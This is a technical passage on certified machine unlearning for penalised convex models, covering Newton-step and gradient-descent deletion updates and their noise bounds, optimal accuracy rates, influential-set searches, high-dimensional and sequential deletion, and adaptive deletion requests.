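2. When a request to delete U arrives, subtract the deleted points' contributions from this matrix. The result, H, is the Hessian of F_R at w_S.
3. Compute w̄ = w_S + (1/n)H⁻¹ Σ ∇ℓ(w_S, z), where the sum runs over U.
4. Add independent normal noise to each weight and release the result.

The request has to include the deleted points, because steps 2 and 3 use them. The steps above follow the fixed convention. Sekhari and colleagues instead average over the retained points and include the penalty in each point's loss. These differences change only the constants.

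The noise depends on how far w̄ can be from w_R. The earlier bound on the Newton error for one point extends directly to m points. Their gradients sum to a vector of length at most mL, so the shift ‖w_S − w_R‖ is at most mL/(λn). The Newton step ignores a term of size at most (M/2)‖w_S − w_R‖² in the gradient, where M again bounds how fast the Hessian changes. Dividing by the curvature λ gives

‖w̄ − w_R‖ ≤ (1/λ)(M/2)(mL/(λn))² = m²L²M/(2n²λ³).

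The comparison run starts from w_R and receives the same noise, so multiplying this bound by √(2 log(1.25/δ))/ε gives a large enough σ. Sekhari and colleagues state a bound four times as large, which allows for averages recomputed over as few as half of the points.

The distance that the noise must hide now falls like 1/n² instead of 1/n, but it grows like m². In d dimensions, the noise vector has length of order √d·m²/(εn²). If we hold that length fixed, the operator can delete on the order of n√ε/d^(1/4) points, compared with nε/√d for a private model left unchanged. For ε = 1 and 10,000 parameters, these are n/10 and n/100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

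### When the bound is worse than doing nothing

For the logistic loss, the second derivative changes at a rate of at most 1/(6√3) as the output varies. With inputs of length at most 1, this gives M ≈ 0.096 and L = 1. The table compares the two bounds for one deletion from 10,000 points.

| λ | Bound with no update, L/(λn) | Bound after a Newton step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0000005 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
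| 0.0022 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.48 |

At λ = 0.01, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the update cuts σ from 0.048 to 0.0023. This reduction disappears when λ falls to √(ML/(2n)), about 0.0022 here. Below that value, an operator relying on the Newton bound would add more noise with the update than without it.

The Newton step can still be accurate at λ = 0.001. With the Gaussian features above, its error can be about 10⁻¹⁰ when the bound is 100. The bound is so much larger because a certificate has to cover the worst case its assumptions allow, and the factor 1/λ³ makes that worst case grow quickly as the penalty weakens.

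### Noise in the training objective

The certified removal method of Guo and colleagues also takes a Newton step, but it adds the noise during training because their definition compares the updated model with ordinary training on R. As in objective perturbation, they add a term ⟨b, w⟩ to the summed training objective, where each component of b is normal with standard deviation σ.

After a deletion, an exact solution for the retained data would make the gradient of the retained objective zero. The Newton step leaves a small gradient u instead. The updated model is then the exact minimiser of the same objective with b − u in place of b. To detect the deletion, an observer would have to tell b − u from b, which is hard if σ is much larger than ‖u‖. The certificate requires

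‖u‖ ≤ σε/√(2 log(1.5/δ)).

For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, the right side is 0.23σ. Guo and colleagues use this value as a limit on the sum of the bounds on ‖u‖ from successive deletions. The operator retrains with a new b when another deletion would push the sum over the limit.

The argument has a gap because limiting the length of u is not enough. Suppose an approximate solver rounded b to a very fine grid before minimising. The leftover gradient would be tiny, but the solver could return only countably many models, and exact training returns one of those with probability zero. The leftover gradient of a Newton step also depends on b, since b helped to determine w_S. A complete proof would also have to limit how fast u changes with b.

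Guo and colleagues bound ‖u‖ in two ways. Their worst-case bound for one deletion is 4ML²/(λ²(n − 1)). The other bound uses the step v that the update actually takes:

‖u‖ ≤ M‖X‖‖v‖‖Xv‖,

where X is the matrix whose rows are the retained inputs and ‖X‖ is its largest singular value. On handwritten digits, the worst-case bound was several orders of magnitude larger than this one, which was itself far above the true value. They also set M to 1/4 for the logistic loss. Using 0.096 instead would make the same budget last for 2.6 times as many deletions.

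Their experiments compared the time for a removal with the time for training from scratch.

| Task | Features | Removal | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | Pixels | 0.04 s | 15.6 s |
| Types of scene, one million photographs | Network trained on public images | 0.48 s | 124 s |
| Positive and negative film reviews | Language model trained on public text | 0.07 s | 61.5 s |
| House numbers | Network trained with differential privacy | 0.27 s | 1.5 hours |

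The removals were between about 250 and 20,000 times faster, but the noise and the stronger penalty reduced accuracy. For the scenes, supporting more than 10,000 removals lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. This loss affects every user from the day of training, even if nobody requests a deletion. Under the definition of Sekhari and colleagues, the model contains no added noise until the first request.

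For the house numbers, Guo and colleagues compared two ways of supporting ten removals. The first used a network that was private throughout, and the second used a private network only to compute features, with removable logistic regressions on top. At ε of about 0.1, the first classified 22.7% of the test images correctly and the second 71.2%.

The size of the Newton step varied greatly between training points. It was largest for oddly shaped 3s and 8s and smallest for typical ones, so deleting an unusual example uses more of the budget.

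### A few gradient steps

*Descent-to-Delete*, by Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, uses ordinary gradient descent on the retained objective, starting from the old model. It requires a smooth loss, which means that the gradient of the objective changes by at most β‖w − w′‖ between w and w′. The number β is an upper limit on the curvature, just as λ is a lower limit. With a step size of 2/(β + λ), every step multiplies the distance to w_R by at most

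q = (β − λ)/(β + λ).

After k steps the distance is at most q^k·mL/(λn), and the operator adds normal noise in proportion to it.

For the logistic loss with unit inputs, β = 0.25 + λ. At λ = 0.01, q is 0.926, and 40 gradient steps reduce the bound for one deletion from 0.01 to about 0.0005, the same as the Newton bound. At λ = 0.001, where the Newton bound was worse than making no update, 289 gradient steps still reduce the distance tenfold. The guarantee does not involve M, so a weak penalty slows the method but never makes the bound worse than making no update.

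Each gradient step passes over all the retained data. In 50 dimensions with 10,000 points, 40 steps take roughly 20 million multiplications, while inverting the Hessian takes roughly 125,000. In 10,000 dimensions with the same number of points, the gradient steps take about 4 billion multiplications and the inversion takes about a trillion.

| Method | What the operator keeps | Main work per deletion | Where the noise enters |
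|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Weights and retained data | Inverting a d × d matrix | Training objective |
| *Descent-to-Delete* | Weights and retained data | k passes over the data | Published weights |
| Sekhari and colleagues | Weights and Hessian | Inverting a d × d matrix | Published weights |

Retraining by gradient descent also converges at the rate q, so the update saves steps only because it has a better starting point. In the example with λ = 0.01, and with parameters restricted to a ball of diameter 10, the formula in *Descent-to-Delete* gives 121 steps for training from an arbitrary start and 40 for the update. The update is therefore three times as fast, a much smaller speedup than Guo and colleagues measured.

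The operator publishes the noisy weights but keeps the exact ones as a starting point for the next deletion. The exact weights can still contain information about deleted points, so the certificate covers only what the operator publishes. *Descent-to-Delete* also analyses a stricter guarantee, perfect unlearning, which covers everything the operator saves. Under this guarantee, the next update must start from the noisy weights and first undo the error that the noise added. With 50 parameters, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the first deletion in the example takes at least 131 steps, compared with 175 for training afresh to the same precision.

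### Using the curvature of the retained data

All these bounds improve if the retained data guarantee a curvature λ_R above λ. If λ is 0.01 and λ_R is 0.05, for example, the bound with no update falls fivefold, from 0.01 to 0.002. The Newton bound has the cube of the curvature in its denominator, so it falls by a factor of 125, from 0.0005 to about 0.000004. For gradient descent, q drops from 0.926 to 0.677, and a tenfold reduction takes 6 steps instead of 30.

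For logistic regression, the data can raise the guaranteed curvature from λ = 0.01 to 0.05 only when there are very few features. If inputs have length at most 1, the eigenvalues of the average of xxᵀ sum to at most 1, so with d features the smallest is at most 1/d. The second derivative of the logistic loss is at most 1/4, so the data can add at most 1/(4d) to the guaranteed curvature, and adding 0.04 requires d ≤ 6. With more features, the data can increase the guaranteed curvature by a large factor only when λ is small.

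Heinzler and colleagues compared the accuracy left by noise based on λ and noise based on λ_R, under the same certificate, after one deletion from a logistic regression on handwritten digits. They reduced the images to between 15 and 50 dimensions by random projection and applied both the Newton step and *Descent-to-Delete*. With a strong penalty, noise based on λ could preserve accuracy. With a weak penalty, it brought the classifiers close to random guessing, while noise based on λ_R could keep them close to the accuracy of retraining. Weak penalties often give the best test accuracy, so tuning tends to select them.

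The noise hardly falls for the original pixels, whose smallest eigenvalue is close to zero. Projecting to a moderate number of dimensions may not be enough either. With the eigenvalues that Heinzler and colleagues measured, λ = 0.0001, 10,000 digits and weight vectors of length at most 1, the Newton bound is 0.004 in 15 dimensions. In 50 dimensions it is 178, which is useless for vectors this short and far above the bound of 0.72 with no update.

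For logistic regression with a known limit on the length of w, the operator can use λ_R without keeping all the data. The operator can store the sum of the matrices xxᵀ, subtract the deleted points' terms and compute the smallest eigenvalue of the result. The method of Sekhari and colleagues would then need to store one more d × d matrix.

### Does updating beat retraining?

Retraining on R satisfies any definition of unlearning exactly, with no noise. But it takes time and requires the operator to keep the data. It can also lose accuracy, because deletion requests may leave a retained set that no longer represents the population. Sekhari and colleagues illustrate this with the average of fair coin flips. If 10,000 flips contain 5,000 heads and a hostile request deletes 1,000 of the heads, the retained average is 0.444. Its squared error is 0.0031, while the expected squared error of the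 full average is only 0.000025. The full average is much more accurate, but it still depends on the deleted points.

Regehr, Kamath and Lowy asked how accurate an unlearning method can be if time and storage do not matter. In *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, they prove that the lowest possible excess risk, for the worst population and the worst deletion of up to m points, is of order

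1/n + (m/n)² exp(−2ε/(d + 2)).

The upper and lower bounds match except for a factor of β/λ. The term 1/n is ordinary sampling error, and the rest is the penalty for unlearning. The proven upper bound for exact retraining has a penalty of (m/n)², which is the same expression without the exponential factor.

In 50 dimensions with ε = 1, the exponential factor is 0.96, so the best possible method is hardly better than retraining. The factor becomes small only when ε is well above d. At ε = 100 it is 0.02, but a certificate at that level offers no meaningful protection, because it allows the probability of an output to differ by a factor of e¹⁰⁰ between the two runs. If m is below √n, the penalty is smaller than the sampling error whatever the value of ε. With 10,000 points, fewer than 100 deletions therefore leave almost nothing to gain over retraining.

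The algorithm that achieves the optimal rate shows why that rate depends on the dimension. It computes both the full-data solution w_S and the solution w_R on the remaining data R. With high probability it returns a random point from a small ball around w_S, and otherwise one from a large ball around w_R. If the data never contained U, the algorithm usually draws from a small ball around w_R and occasionally from the same large ball. The large ball is just wide enough to contain the small ball around w_S for any full dataset S that could have left R after deletion.

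An observer can distinguish the runs only by the position of the small ball, so the small ball's density must be at most e^ε times the density from the large ball alone. In d dimensions, halving a ball's radius divides its volume by 2^d, so a small ball is too dense unless ε is of order d. In 50 dimensions, the small ball's radius can be less than the bound on the removal shift only if ε exceeds 36.

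To prove that no other method can do better, Regehr and colleagues consider estimating the mean of a population in which a small fraction of points lie at an unknown vector v and the rest at zero. An adversary can almost always request the deletion of every nonzero point in the sample, which leaves only zeros whatever v was. Although the operator can still read v from the request, the certificate requires the output distribution to be close to the one from a run on zeros alone. For the estimate to be accurate, that single distribution would have to give enough probability to a separate region for every possible v, and the number of these regions grows exponentially with d. The argument holds for any δ up to 1/5, so allowing a small δ does not improve the rate, although it greatly reduces the noise needed for differential privacy.

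The result counts errors both in the model released after a deletion and in the comparison model, which is trained on the smaller dataset without a deletion request. Earlier work, including that of Sekhari and colleagues, measured only the model released after a deletion. Under that measure, an algorithm can reach a slightly better rate by deliberately making the comparison model very noisy. Regehr and colleagues consider this contrary to the purpose of unlearning, because the operator hides the deletion by making the comparison model worse.

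They also give new rates for earlier methods. The table shows the penalty that each method adds to the sampling error of 0.0001, for n = 10,000, d = 50 and a pure guarantee with ε = 1. All constants are set to 1, including those that depend on λ.

| Method | Penalty | m = 100 | m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private model, no update | d²m²/(ε²n²) | 0.25 | 25 |
| Newton step | (m/n)² + d²m⁴/(ε²n⁴) | 0.00013 | 0.26 |
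| Solver started at w_S, then noise | (m/n)² | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Retraining | (m/n)² | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Best possible | (m/n)² exp(−2ε/(d + 2)) | 0.000096 | 0.0096 |

Sekhari and colleagues proved a penalty for the Newton step with the larger leading term m/n, which is 0.01 for 100 deletions. Regehr and colleagues improve it by bounding the squared distance to the best parameters, which controls the excess risk of a smooth loss. The noise term exceeds the retraining penalty when m is greater than εn/d, which is 200 in this example. With Gaussian noise and a positive δ, the noise term contains d log(1/δ) instead of d².

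The third row corrects a 2025 analysis by Allouah and colleagues. Their method starts a solver at w_S, runs it on the retained data and adds noise. Their proof assumed that the gradient of the expected loss is zero at the minimiser of the training loss, which is generally false. The corrected rate matches that of retraining if the solver is precise enough and the noise is small. Allouah and colleagues have since corrected their analysis.

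These results imply that, in more than a few dimensions, updating cannot be much more accurate than retraining at any ε that gives useful protection. It can be much faster, since a Newton step with a stored Hessian takes the same time for ten thousand points as for ten million. The optimal algorithm takes at least as long as retraining, because it solves for both w_S and w_R, and it gains accuracy only when ε is large. Regehr and colleagues leave open whether any method can reach the optimal rate without a full pass over the data.

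The deletion capacity of n/d^(1/4) likewise improves on that of a private model that the operator leaves unchanged, but for a fixed tolerance, retraining can handle the deletion of a constant fraction of the data in any dimension. Sekhari and colleagues excluded retraining from their comparison by allowing only storage that does not grow with n.

### What can be certified for the hinge loss?

The Newton argument fails for the hinge loss because the loss has a kink at a score of 1, so no finite M bounds the change in its Hessian. Sekhari and colleagues mention linear support vector machines as a case where their update is especially fast because the Hessian is diagonal, but their theorem does not cover the hinge loss. Away from the kink, the Hessian of the regularised objective is λI. In the earlier three-point machine, the Newton step would therefore move w by 0.5 even when deleting the point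 leaves the correct w unchanged. An operator who set M = 0 because the Hessian looks constant would add no noise to the incorrect w.

Exact methods avoid the problem. Deleting points with zero dual coefficients requires no update, and the decremental algorithm of Cauwenberghs and Poggio handles the other points. An exact update produces the same model as retraining, so ε = 0, although Guo and colleagues remark that work on such methods offers no formal guarantee of indistinguishability. The operator must store all the remaining training data and, in practice, allow for rounding errors.

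An approximate solver can provide a certificate too, because the dual problem shows how close it is to the minimum. For any coefficients αᵢ between 0 and 1 on the retained points, let w(α) = (1/(λn)) Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ. Then

F_R(w_R) ≥ (1/n) Σ αᵢ − (λ/2)‖w(α)‖².

The duality gap g is F_R(w(α)) minus the right-hand side, and the operator can compute it without knowing w_R. Strong convexity then gives ‖w(α) − w_R‖ ≤ √(2g/λ). The operator can start from the old coefficients of the retained points, run any deterministic solver until g falls below a fixed public tolerance, and add noise. With λ = 0.01 and a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, each run ends within 0.0014 of w_R, so the two centres are at most 0.0028 apart. Without an update, the bound is 0.01 for one deletion from 10,000 points. The noise can be cut by a factor of ten by making the tolerance 100 times smaller.

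Leaving the model unchanged also works for the hinge loss, because the bound mL/(λn) covers it. Huang and Canonne prove more generally that private training gives unlearning with no later update for any Lipschitz convex loss, including the hinge. The certificate of the optimal algorithm above still holds, since its proof uses only the bound on the removal shift, but the algorithm's accuracy guarantee needs a smooth loss. Regehr and colleagues leave the best possible rates for losses with kinks as an open problem. As before, any intercept must be penalised.

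Training with the smoothed hinge from earlier, t log(1 + e^((1−s)/t)), makes the Newton argument valid, but M becomes 0.096/t². With t = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the Newton bound for one deletion is 0.048, almost five times the bound with no update. Gradient descent works better, needing 289 steps for a tenfold reduction. Both certificates apply only to a model trained with the smoothed loss, so an operator who has already trained an ordinary support vector machine cannot use them.

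## Do one-point estimates hold for many removals and many parameters?

Estimates built for one removal from a small model can fail when a deletion request covers thousands of records, or when a model has as many parameters as training points. Both failures are due to leverage. Removing a point raises the leverage of points that resemble it, and in a model with as many parameters as training points, leverages stay large however much data there is.

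### Why the effects of single removals do not add up

The ridge regression calculation for one point extends to a set U. With eᵢ again the residual before the removal and G the summed curvature,

(G − Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ)(w_S − w_R) = Σ eᵢxᵢ,

where both sums run over U. The right side is a plain sum over the removed points. But each of these points also takes its curvature out of the matrix on the left, so less remains to limit the movement. In terms of leverage, removing point i raises the leverage of point j from hⱼ to

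hⱼ + hᵢⱼ²/(1 − hᵢ), where hᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀG⁻¹xⱼ.

The increase is large when the two points are near-duplicates far from the rest of the data. Suppose λn = 1 and the training set has five points with one feature. Point A is at x = 1 with label 4, points B and C are both at x = 2 with label 3, and two more points are at x = 1 with label −2. Then G = 12 and the fitted weight is 1.

| Removed | New weight | Actual fall | Sum of single-removal falls | Influence estimate |
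|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.727 | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.167 |
| A and B | 0.286 | 0.714 | 0.523 | 0.417 |
| B and C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 |

B has a leverage of 1/3 with C present and 1/2 after C is removed. Removing either point alone changes little because the other keeps the weight high. Removing both has four times the effect of removing one, and three times the effect that the influence function predicts for the pair. Adding single-removal effects, whether exact or estimated with influence functions, also wrongly ranks A and B as the most influential pair instead of B and C.

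### How well do additive estimates work on real data?

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested the influence function on penalised logistic regressions for five tasks, including hospital readmission, spam and handwritten digits. For each task they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. They chose most groups so that the points had similar features or similar gradients, or all helped or all harmed the prediction for one test point. They then refitted the model without each group in turn.

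The estimates were often much too small, but they ranked the groups well. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects, which is 1 when the two orders agree completely, was between 0.89 and 0.99. It was also high for naturally occurring groups. For example, it was 0.77 to 0.86 for the effect on test loss of removing all the sentences one crowdworker wrote.

A formula for removing m copies of one point helps explain both findings. The Newton step's estimate of the change in a prediction is then the influence estimate divided by 1 − mh, where h is the leverage of one copy. The influence function therefore underestimates the effect, but it still ranks groups correctly if the missing factor, 1/(1 − mh), is similar for all of them. In the five-point example, the factor is 1.7 for removing A and B together and 3 for removing B and C, which is enough to reverse the order of the two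 pairs. Koh and colleagues constructed datasets on which the ranking failed, and others on which the influence function and the Newton step disagreed even about the direction of the change. They left open why the influence function does so much better on real datasets.

When the group is known in advance, a Newton step for the whole group is a better choice than the additive estimate, and it was much more accurate in the reported experiments. For a linear model and a group of m points, the correction requires only an m × m matrix of leverages and cross terms once the inverse of the full Hessian is available.

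### The search for the most influential set

A good average ranking is less reassuring when the goal is to find the one group whose removal changes the result most. Broderick, Giordano and Meager began such a search in 2020, asking how few observations must be dropped to overturn a published conclusion. Their method computes each observation's influence on the quantity of interest and drops those with the largest values. According to *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025), they found econometric datasets in which dropping less than 1% of the data significantly altered the fit.

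One refit is enough to confirm that removing a proposed set overturns the conclusion, but if the search finds no such set, one may still exist. According to *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024), a central weakness of these searches is the assumption that single-point effects add up. A common alternative is a greedy search, which removes the most influential point, refits, and repeats. In the five-point example, the greedy search removes A first, then B, and stops at a weight of 0.286. It never finds the set of B and C because it cannot put A back. Trying every set is rarely possible. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 points from 100, and checking them all would take 200 days at a microsecond each.

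Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, solve the problem exactly for a regression with one coefficient. The fall in the coefficient is then a ratio,

Σ eᵢxᵢ / (G − Σ xᵢ²),

with both sums over the removed set. This ratio exceeds a number η exactly when the sum of the scores eᵢxᵢ + ηxᵢ² over the set exceeds ηG. So for any η, the k points with the highest scores are the best candidates. The algorithm starts at η = 0, takes the top k points, sets η to their ratio, and repeats until the set stops changing.

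In the example with k = 2, the first round picks A and B, with a ratio of 5/7. At η = 5/7, A scores 3.71 and each duplicate scores 4.86, so the second round picks B and C, with a ratio of 1. The third round picks them again, which proves that no pair lowers the weight further. For a million observations and sets of 100,000, the search took less than 0.2 seconds.

Konrad and Kuschnig applied the method to seven randomised trials of microcredit, the smallest with 961 participants or households. Removing a single observation reverses the sign of the estimated effect in two trials, and removing 15 is enough to reverse it in all seven. Greedy search usually came close to the largest possible change, but often chose different observations from those that produce it. In a trial from Mongolia, one bad early choice left greedy search well short of the largest possible change for all larger sets.

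When a regression contains other variables, even just an intercept, the method first removes their effect using the full data, then holds the result fixed. A refit would repeat that step without the removed points, so the guarantee of exactness does not quite cover the refitted coefficient. The difference should be small when 15 of 961 observations are removed, but it can matter when the removed set is a large share of the data.

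An exact search can also certify robustness by proving that no set of k removals changes the conclusion, but this is much harder with more coefficients. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023) found that general-purpose exact solvers are useful in a few dimensions, but that ruling out small influential sets is a serious bottleneck from three dimensions upwards. *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2024) gave the first non-trivial certificates for datasets with four or more dimensions. Its algorithm ran on well-known econometric datasets with hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of samples.

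The curvature λ gives a crude bound for any penalised convex model. Removing m points moves the solution by at most the sum of the m largest gradient lengths, divided by λn. In the five-point example, this bound is 6 for two removals, while the largest actual change is 1. The bound assumes that the remaining data contribute no curvature, but G is still at least 4 after any two removals, and using this value lowers the bound to 1.5. In several dimensions, finding the removals that leave the least curvature in some direction itself requires searching over subsets.

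### When parameters grow with the data

The average leverage is at most d/n, so it tends to zero as n grows if the number of parameters d stays fixed. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when d grows in proportion to n. The inputs are normally distributed with length about 1, and each true weight has constant size, so the weight vector has length of order √d and typical outputs stay about the same size as d grows. The total penalty λn is held fixed.

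When the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of data points n, leverages stay roughly constant. In one simulation with as many parameters as points, the average leverage was 0.44. At that leverage, the influence function captures only 56% of the shift caused by removing a point in ridge regression. The length of the shift stays constant as the dataset grows.

The Newton step corrects for leverage, but it ignores how the curvature changes on the way to w_R. The size of this error follows from a short calculation:

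1. The removal shift has constant length and spreads over d weights, so it changes the output at a typical retained point by about 1/√d.
2. The gradient term that the Newton step ignores is a weighted sum of the retained inputs. Each weight is proportional to the square of the change in output, so it is about 1/d.
3. The n weights together form a vector of length about √n/d, which is of order 1/√n when d is proportional to n.
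4. The retained objective has enough curvature for the error in the parameters to be of the same order, 1/√n.

Zou and colleagues prove this rate up to logarithmic factors, and their simulated errors fall at the same rate.

Even an error of 1/√n can require a lot of noise, because the noise must hide it in d dimensions. The paper uses a pure guarantee (δ = 0) and the same kind of noise as Chaudhuri and colleagues. If r bounds the Newton error, this noise has length of about dr/ε. A new input points in an essentially random direction relative to the noise, so its output changes by about √d·r/ε. With r = 1/√n, the change is √(d/n)/ε, which does not shrink as the dataset grows if d grows in proportion to n. If d = n and ε = 1, the noise in each output is about as large as the output itself, even though the operator has deleted only one point.

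A second Newton step starts much closer to w_R than the first and reduces the proven error bound to order 1/n. The noise in the outputs then falls like 1/√n. In simulations, the error after two steps was smaller, of order n^(−3/2).

For m deletions, the theory requires m to grow more slowly than n^(1/3). The number of steps must exceed

1 + log₂((1 + a)/(1 − 3a)), where a = log(m + 1)/log n.

Applied literally to a million points, this means two steps for one deletion, three for ten and five for fifty. The restriction on m may be stricter than necessary, because in simulations the error after one step grew in proportion to m, while the proof allows for growth in proportion to m^(3/2).

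The earlier worst-case bound on the Newton error, m²L²M/(2n²λ³), is valid here but too loose to be useful. With λn fixed at 1 and the logistic constants used before, the bound is about 480 for one deletion from 10,000 points and grows with n, while the actual error is of order 0.01. Sekhari and colleagues' favourable deletion capacity assumes that λ is constant. Holding λ fixed would satisfy this assumption, but would limit the solution's length to L/λ, while the true weight vector has length of order √d. The fitted model's output at a typical new input would then shrink towards zero.

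The smaller bounds hold for most random datasets from the assumed population but not for every dataset, so the certificate can fail on an unusual one.

### One step or two?

Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, reach the opposite conclusion about the number of steps. They use the same bound on the Newton error and nearly the same assumptions, but define the guarantee differently. Telling the updated model from the retrained one must be at least as hard as telling a normal variable with mean 0 from one with mean ε, both with variance 1. Adding normal noise with standard deviation r/ε to each weight achieves this in any dimension.

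| | Pure guarantee | Gaussian guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the noise | dr/ε | √d·r/ε |
| Change in a typical output | √d·r/ε | r/ε |
| The same after one Newton step, ε = 1 and d = n | constant | 1/√n |
| The same after two Newton steps, ε = 1 and d = n | 1/√n | 1/n |

The entries omit constants and logarithms, and the last row uses the proved error of order 1/n.

The pure definition limits the ratio of the two densities at every output. The ratio is largest when the noise points along the line between the two models, which almost never happens in high dimensions. For a typical output, the logarithm of the ratio is only about ε/√d, which with 10,000 parameters is 1% of the permitted ε. Most of the noise is therefore needed only to meet the limit at outputs that hardly ever occur.

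Pandey and colleagues present the Gaussian definition as the natural one in high dimensions. But the ordinary (ε, δ) guarantee with a positive δ also permits Gaussian noise, so it too needs only one step. As in private training, the number of steps needed depends on whether the definition allows for rare exceptions.

Both groups simulated ridge-penalised logistic regression with as many parameters as points. Zou and colleagues set ε = 0.1 and found that the noise needed after one step ruined the predictions, but that the model after two steps had nearly the same losses as exact retraining. They estimated the noise level by extrapolating from a random sample of removals, so the simulation illustrates the theory but does not certify any particular model.

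Pandey and colleagues compared both kinds of noise after a single step, for n between 500 and 5,000 and ε = 0.75. They measured the difference in loss on new points between the updated and retrained models. With the noise for the pure guarantee, this difference hardly changed as n grew, but with Gaussian noise it fell at a rate close to 1/√n, or by a factor of about three over the range. However, the same ε does not give the same protection under the two definitions. At ε = 0.75, an observer who wrongly flags 5% of retrained models can detect up to 18.5% of updated ones under the Gaussian definition, but at most 10.6% under the pure one. The comparison therefore favours Gaussian noise by a constant factor, which cannot explain the different rates.

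The proof for one step requires the number of deletions, m, to grow more slowly than n^(1/4), where n is the number of training points. For a million points, that means well below 32 deletions. This limit may also be too strict, because the difference in loss grew roughly like m^1.4 in the simulations, while the proof allows for m².

### Deletions that arrive one after another

An operator who handles deletion requests one at a time starts each update from the result of the previous one. Suppose the errors add up, as the deletion budget of Guo and colleagues assumes, and each update adds an error of 1/√n. After removing a quarter of the n points one by one, the total error can grow like √n.

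Errors need not accumulate in this way if each Newton step uses the gradient of the whole retained objective, not just that of the deleted point, because the step then also corrects errors left by earlier updates. The inherited error enters the new error only through its square, so an inherited error of 1/√n adds a term of order 1/n. Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* that the error then stays of order 1/√n, up to logarithms, throughout the deletion of any fixed fraction of the data. They assume that d is proportional to n but smaller than n, and use the (ε, δ) guarantee with normal noise.

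The number of Newton steps per deletion depends on what the operator may keep and what the guarantee covers. T is the total number of deletions, and the rates omit logarithmic factors.

| May keep unpublished weights | Guarantee covers | Steps per deletion | Noise on each weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Each published model alone | 1 | 1/√n |
| Yes | All published models together | 2 | √T/n |
| No | Each published model alone | 2 | 1/n |
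| No | All published models together | 3 | √T/n |

Covering all the models together matters because an observer can average many noisy releases. The noise must be √T times as large for the same error, so the operator must compute each update more accurately to keep the noise tolerable. An operator who may keep only published weights must start each update from a noisy model. Noise of 1/√n on each of d weights moves that starting point by a constant distance, as far as the removal shifts the model. Shang and colleagues prove that, for their choice of error tolerances and noise, the numbers of steps in the table cannot be reduced in general.

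Each Newton step uses conjugate gradients, an iterative method that multiplies the Hessian by vectors instead of inverting it. The number of iterations grows only as a power of log n. After every Newton step, the operator checks whether the gradient of the retained objective is small enough to guarantee that w_R is close. If the gradient is too large after the permitted steps, gradient descent finishes the update.

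The main experiment trained a logistic regression with 300 parameters on 1,200 points, then removed 300 of those points one at a time. The data had very uneven curvature, which slows gradient descent. When the guarantee covered the whole sequence, gradient descent needed at least 125 times as much arithmetic as the Newton method. Over ten repetitions, only 14 of 3,000 deletions needed the fallback after three Newton steps.

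Another experiment, with even curvature, measured the distance to the retrained solution during the last deletion. The update started from the published model, which was 2.8 away on average, mostly because of the noise. The first Newton step reduced this distance to 0.12, and the final distance, before new noise was added, was about 0.00002.

### Requests that respond to the model

Their analysis assumes that the order of deletions does not depend on the data, but in practice it often does. Someone may ask for deletion because the published model reveals something about them or leads to their being treated badly. Gupta and colleagues showed in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) that guarantees for requests fixed in advance can fail when people choose their requests after seeing the model.

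Methods that reuse random numbers can fail when deletion requests depend on the published model. Suppose a model is trained with a random term ⟨b, w⟩ in the objective, as in the method of Guo and colleagues, and every update is exact. Someone who knows the training data can calculate b from the published weights, then request the deletion of record 1 if the first component of b is positive and of record 2 otherwise. The operator keeps the same b. If record 1 was deleted, the first component of b is therefore always positive, whereas retraining from scratch without record 1 would draw a new b whose first component is negative half the time. An outcome with probability one half under retraining has probability zero after the deletion, so the guarantee fails for every δ below one half, whatever ε is. If either request had been fixed in advance, deletion and retraining would have produced identical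 distributions.

Drawing new noise for each release avoids this problem. In Shang and colleagues' method, the gradient check limits the distance to w_R however the requests were chosen, so fresh noise should still hide that distance. But their proof that one to three steps are enough depends on a fixed order, and they leave adaptive requests as an open problem.

Even exact retraining can leak information about a deleted record if that record influenced someone else's decision to withdraw. Suppose the first published model reveals that a patient's label is +1, and another person withdraws their own record because of it. If the patient's record is deleted later, the other person's record is still missing from the retained set. A model that matches retraining perfectly may reveal that absence, and with it the patient's label.

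### Removing a whole kind of data

Deletion requests may also cluster in one jurisdiction, where people exercise a new legal right, or around one sensitive topic, as Guo and Cao (2026) point out in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*. The retained data then no longer resemble the original data. Guo and Cao state that existing certified methods assume randomly chosen deletions, but worst-case convex bounds, such as mL/(λn), cover every set of m points. Biased deletions make the actual changes larger but do not invalidate these certificates.

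When the penalty is weak, the gradients of all the points sum to nearly zero at the solution, so those of randomly chosen points largely cancel. If each gradient has length 1, the gradients of 100 random points typically sum to a vector of length about 10, while those of 100 points with the same gradient sum to a vector of length 100. If the curvature is similar, removing the 100 points with the same gradient shifts the parameters ten times as far, and the error of a Newton step can be a hundred times as large.

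A biased removal can also take away nearly all the curvature in some direction. Suppose one feature records a treatment that only one group of patients received, and it is uncorrelated with the other features. The data contribute 0.04 to the curvature for its weight, and the penalty adds λ = 0.001. If the whole group is removed, only the penalty acts on that weight, so refitting sets it to zero. The influence function uses the old curvature of 0.041 and predicts that the weight will fall by only 1/41, or 2.4%. A Newton step using the retained data's curvature sets it to exactly zero.

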